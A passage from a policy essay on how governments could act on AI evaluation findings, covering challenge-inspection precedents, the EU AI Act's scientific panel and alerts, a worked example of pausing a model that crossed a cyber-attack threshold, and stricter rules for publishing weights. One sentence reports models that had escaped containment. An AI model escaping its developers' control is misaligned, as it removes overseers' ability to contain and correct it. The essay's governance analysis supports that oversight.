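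Neither procedure has a record of use. The test ban treaty has never entered into force, and no country appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) still has to report on whether it is ready to carry one out, as in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one in 2018 instead of launching air strikes. A favourable default evidently does not help if no member country will make the request. The OPCW's staff cannot make it themselves, and in October 2025, as allegations of chemical weapons use grew, the OPCW (2025) reminded its members that only they could act.

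Governments may be just as reluctant to accuse each other over AI. A drafter can reduce the diplomatic strain by having an institute's finding start the procedure automatically, so that no minister has to make an accusation. Requiring institutes to file an adverse result within a fixed time would also help. Mengesha cites a precedent in the International Health Regulations, which require countries to pass on warning signs within set time limits. An institute under pressure from its government could still stay silent, but it would be breaking the agreement.

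### The European alternative: one authority

The European Union avoids conflicting national findings on general-purpose AI models by having a single authority, the European Commission, decide through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also talk to the provider first and, if the provider offers safety commitments, make them binding.

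Under Article 90 of the Act, a panel of scientists may warn the Commission by sending its AI Office a "qualified alert". The panel may do so if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations meet those conditions. The Commission may then investigate, after informing a board of national representatives.

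The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of all the panel's members, including those who do not vote, to issue an alert. The Commission appointed 60 experts on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), so an alert needs 31 votes. Only a third of the members, or 20, must support a request for the Commission to demand information from a developer.

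That is a high bar for a warning, because the panel's expertise ranges from fundamental rights to biological weapons. A dozen cyber specialists who had all seen the same dangerous result would still have to persuade 19 colleagues. The panel could make agreement easier to reach with a "silence procedure", which counts members who do not object as agreeing. The regulation requires the panel's voting rules to include one, but it is unclear whether the panel would use it for alerts.

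An alert does not bind the Commission either. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act or close the alert, but it can ask for more information, and the two weeks do not begin until the alert is complete. An international procedure should avoid this arrangement because it lets the recipient of a warning delay its own deadline.

The panel has had little time to use these powers. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from late November, reports that the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment. It does not mention an alert. Three advocacy groups, along with two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, want the Commission to follow up by using its other powers, up to removing models from the market (letter summarised in Uuk,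 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

A single authority settles which finding counts, and can do so quickly, but it can also make its own errors. If the Commission evaluated models as accurately as one institute in the example, its decisions would produce a loss of 0.69 per model at *C* = 20, the same as the home-country rule. It could reduce that loss by commissioning several separate evaluations, and the Act lets it appoint panel members to carry them out.

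Copying the arrangement worldwide is the harder problem, because EU countries had already given the Commission power over their common market, while no comparable body has authority over both the United States and China. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which the advocacy groups' letter asks the EU to support. Such a board could run the procedure below without having the final say on any model.

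### One finding, day by day

Suppose ten governments have joined an agreement with a small secretariat. Three institutes test each new model before release, and the agreed threshold is a working attack on at least three of five listed, well-defended systems. A company in country A plans to offer a model through its own servers. Institutes A and C each managed one attack with the model and cleared it, but Institute B managed three.

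| Day | Who acts | What they do | If they refuse or run late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | Files its adverse finding with full logs | Without the logs, the finding has no effect |
| 1 | Secretariat | Checks that the file is complete and concerns the right model and threshold | The procedure continues without the check |
| 2 | A's government | Orders the company to hold the release until day 21 | The other nine governments close their markets to the model |
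| 4 | The eight governments other than A's and B's | May stop the pause as abusive, with six votes | The pause continues |
| 5 | The company | Gives the version B tested to institute D, which the secretariat has drawn by lot | The clock stops, and the pause continues until D has access |
| 17 | D | Reports the result of the retest | D gets ten more days, after which the pause lapses |
| 21 | The same eight governments | May set D's result aside, with six votes | D's result stands |

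B files on a Monday. The secretariat notices that the log of the third attack does not include the target's settings, and B supplies them the same evening. A's government announces that it thinks B is mistaken, but its opinion has no legal effect at this stage, and on Wednesday it orders the company to wait. Five of the eight uninvolved governments, some of which had been promised early access to the model, vote to stop the pause, one vote short of the number needed.

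D leads the retest, with staff from A, B and C in the room. It begins by following B's records. Two of the three attacks work again, but the third fails. According to the settings, it had worked for B because B's copy of the target lacked a security update that the agreed list required. If the retest ended there, B's finding would fail because the model would have broken into only two systems instead of three. But B had run out of time before trying the last two systems on the list, so D tries B's method on both, and the model breaks into one of them. On day 17, D reports working attacks on three of the five systems.

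A's government now has four days to find six votes against D's result, but it finds only three. On day 21 the provisional pause becomes a full one. Based on the rates above, the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is 61%, so a pause is worthwhile even if a miss is somewhat less harmful than a false alarm. If D had broken into neither of the remaining systems, the company could have released the model that day, after a delay of about three weeks.

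To end the full pause, the company can retrain the model and ask D to test it again. If D recommends lifting the pause, it ends unless six of the eight uninvolved governments vote within 72 hours to keep it. This is close to the test ban treaty's rule for ending an inspection.

The most debatable entry in the table is the lapse of the pause after D's extra ten days. With no retest, the chance of a crossing is still 8%. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the expected loss is 1.6 from releasing the model and 0.92 from a full pause, so the evidence favours continuing the pause. The lapse is a concession to governments like A's, which would be very unlikely to join an agreement that let one foreign finding hold up a model indefinitely. So that nobody gains by stalling, the lapse should apply only when the delay is D's fault, the clock should stop if the company or A's government causes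 the delay, and the pause should end at once if B refuses to answer questions about its records.

The most serious refusal comes on day 2, if A's government will not give the order. The company can then release the model at home, and closing nine foreign markets will not keep the model from an attacker with an account in A. The closures cost the company sales, which may be enough pressure if it earns most of its money abroad. Mengesha suggests bonds that a party forfeits if it fails to act when its declared trigger is met. A bond might sway a company, but the money would matter little to a large government that believed it was winning a race. The agreement can at least define the refusal as a breach beforehand, so that the other nine do not spend the first week arguing about whether they may respond.

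Some governments, such as Britain's, have no power to give such an order. Before joining, each would have to pass a law that lets it give the order within two days, based on a foreign institute's finding.

### Releases that nobody can undo

If D wrongly clears the model in the example, the company can still withdraw it from its servers. A developer cannot recall published weights, so the procedure needs a separate track for decisions to publish them.

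That track would start with the standstill proposed earlier on publishing weights, and an adverse finding would extend it until the case closed.

Clearing the model should also take more evidence. A miss is permanent when the weights are public, so suppose it is 200 times as bad as a false alarm. After one adverse finding, two clearing ones and a clean retest, the chance of a crossing is 0.9%, which is low enough to justify release only if *C* is below about 110. A second clean retest by another institute would lower the chance to about 0.1% and raise that limit to about 1,040, provided the two teams' errors are independent. At *C* = 200, requiring two clean retests would give an expected loss of about 0.67 per model, even if it doubled the length of the provisional pause, compared with 0.78 for the strictest-finding rule and 0.98 for the procedure with one retest.

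At the assumed rates, all three institutes would clear nearly 3% of the models that have crossed the threshold, and retests would not catch them. A compulsory period of hosted access before publication would give outside researchers a chance to find what the institutes missed while the developer could still act on it. The few days Moonshot planned for Kimi K3 would be too short. Two months would be more useful, and the developer could sell access to the model in the meantime.
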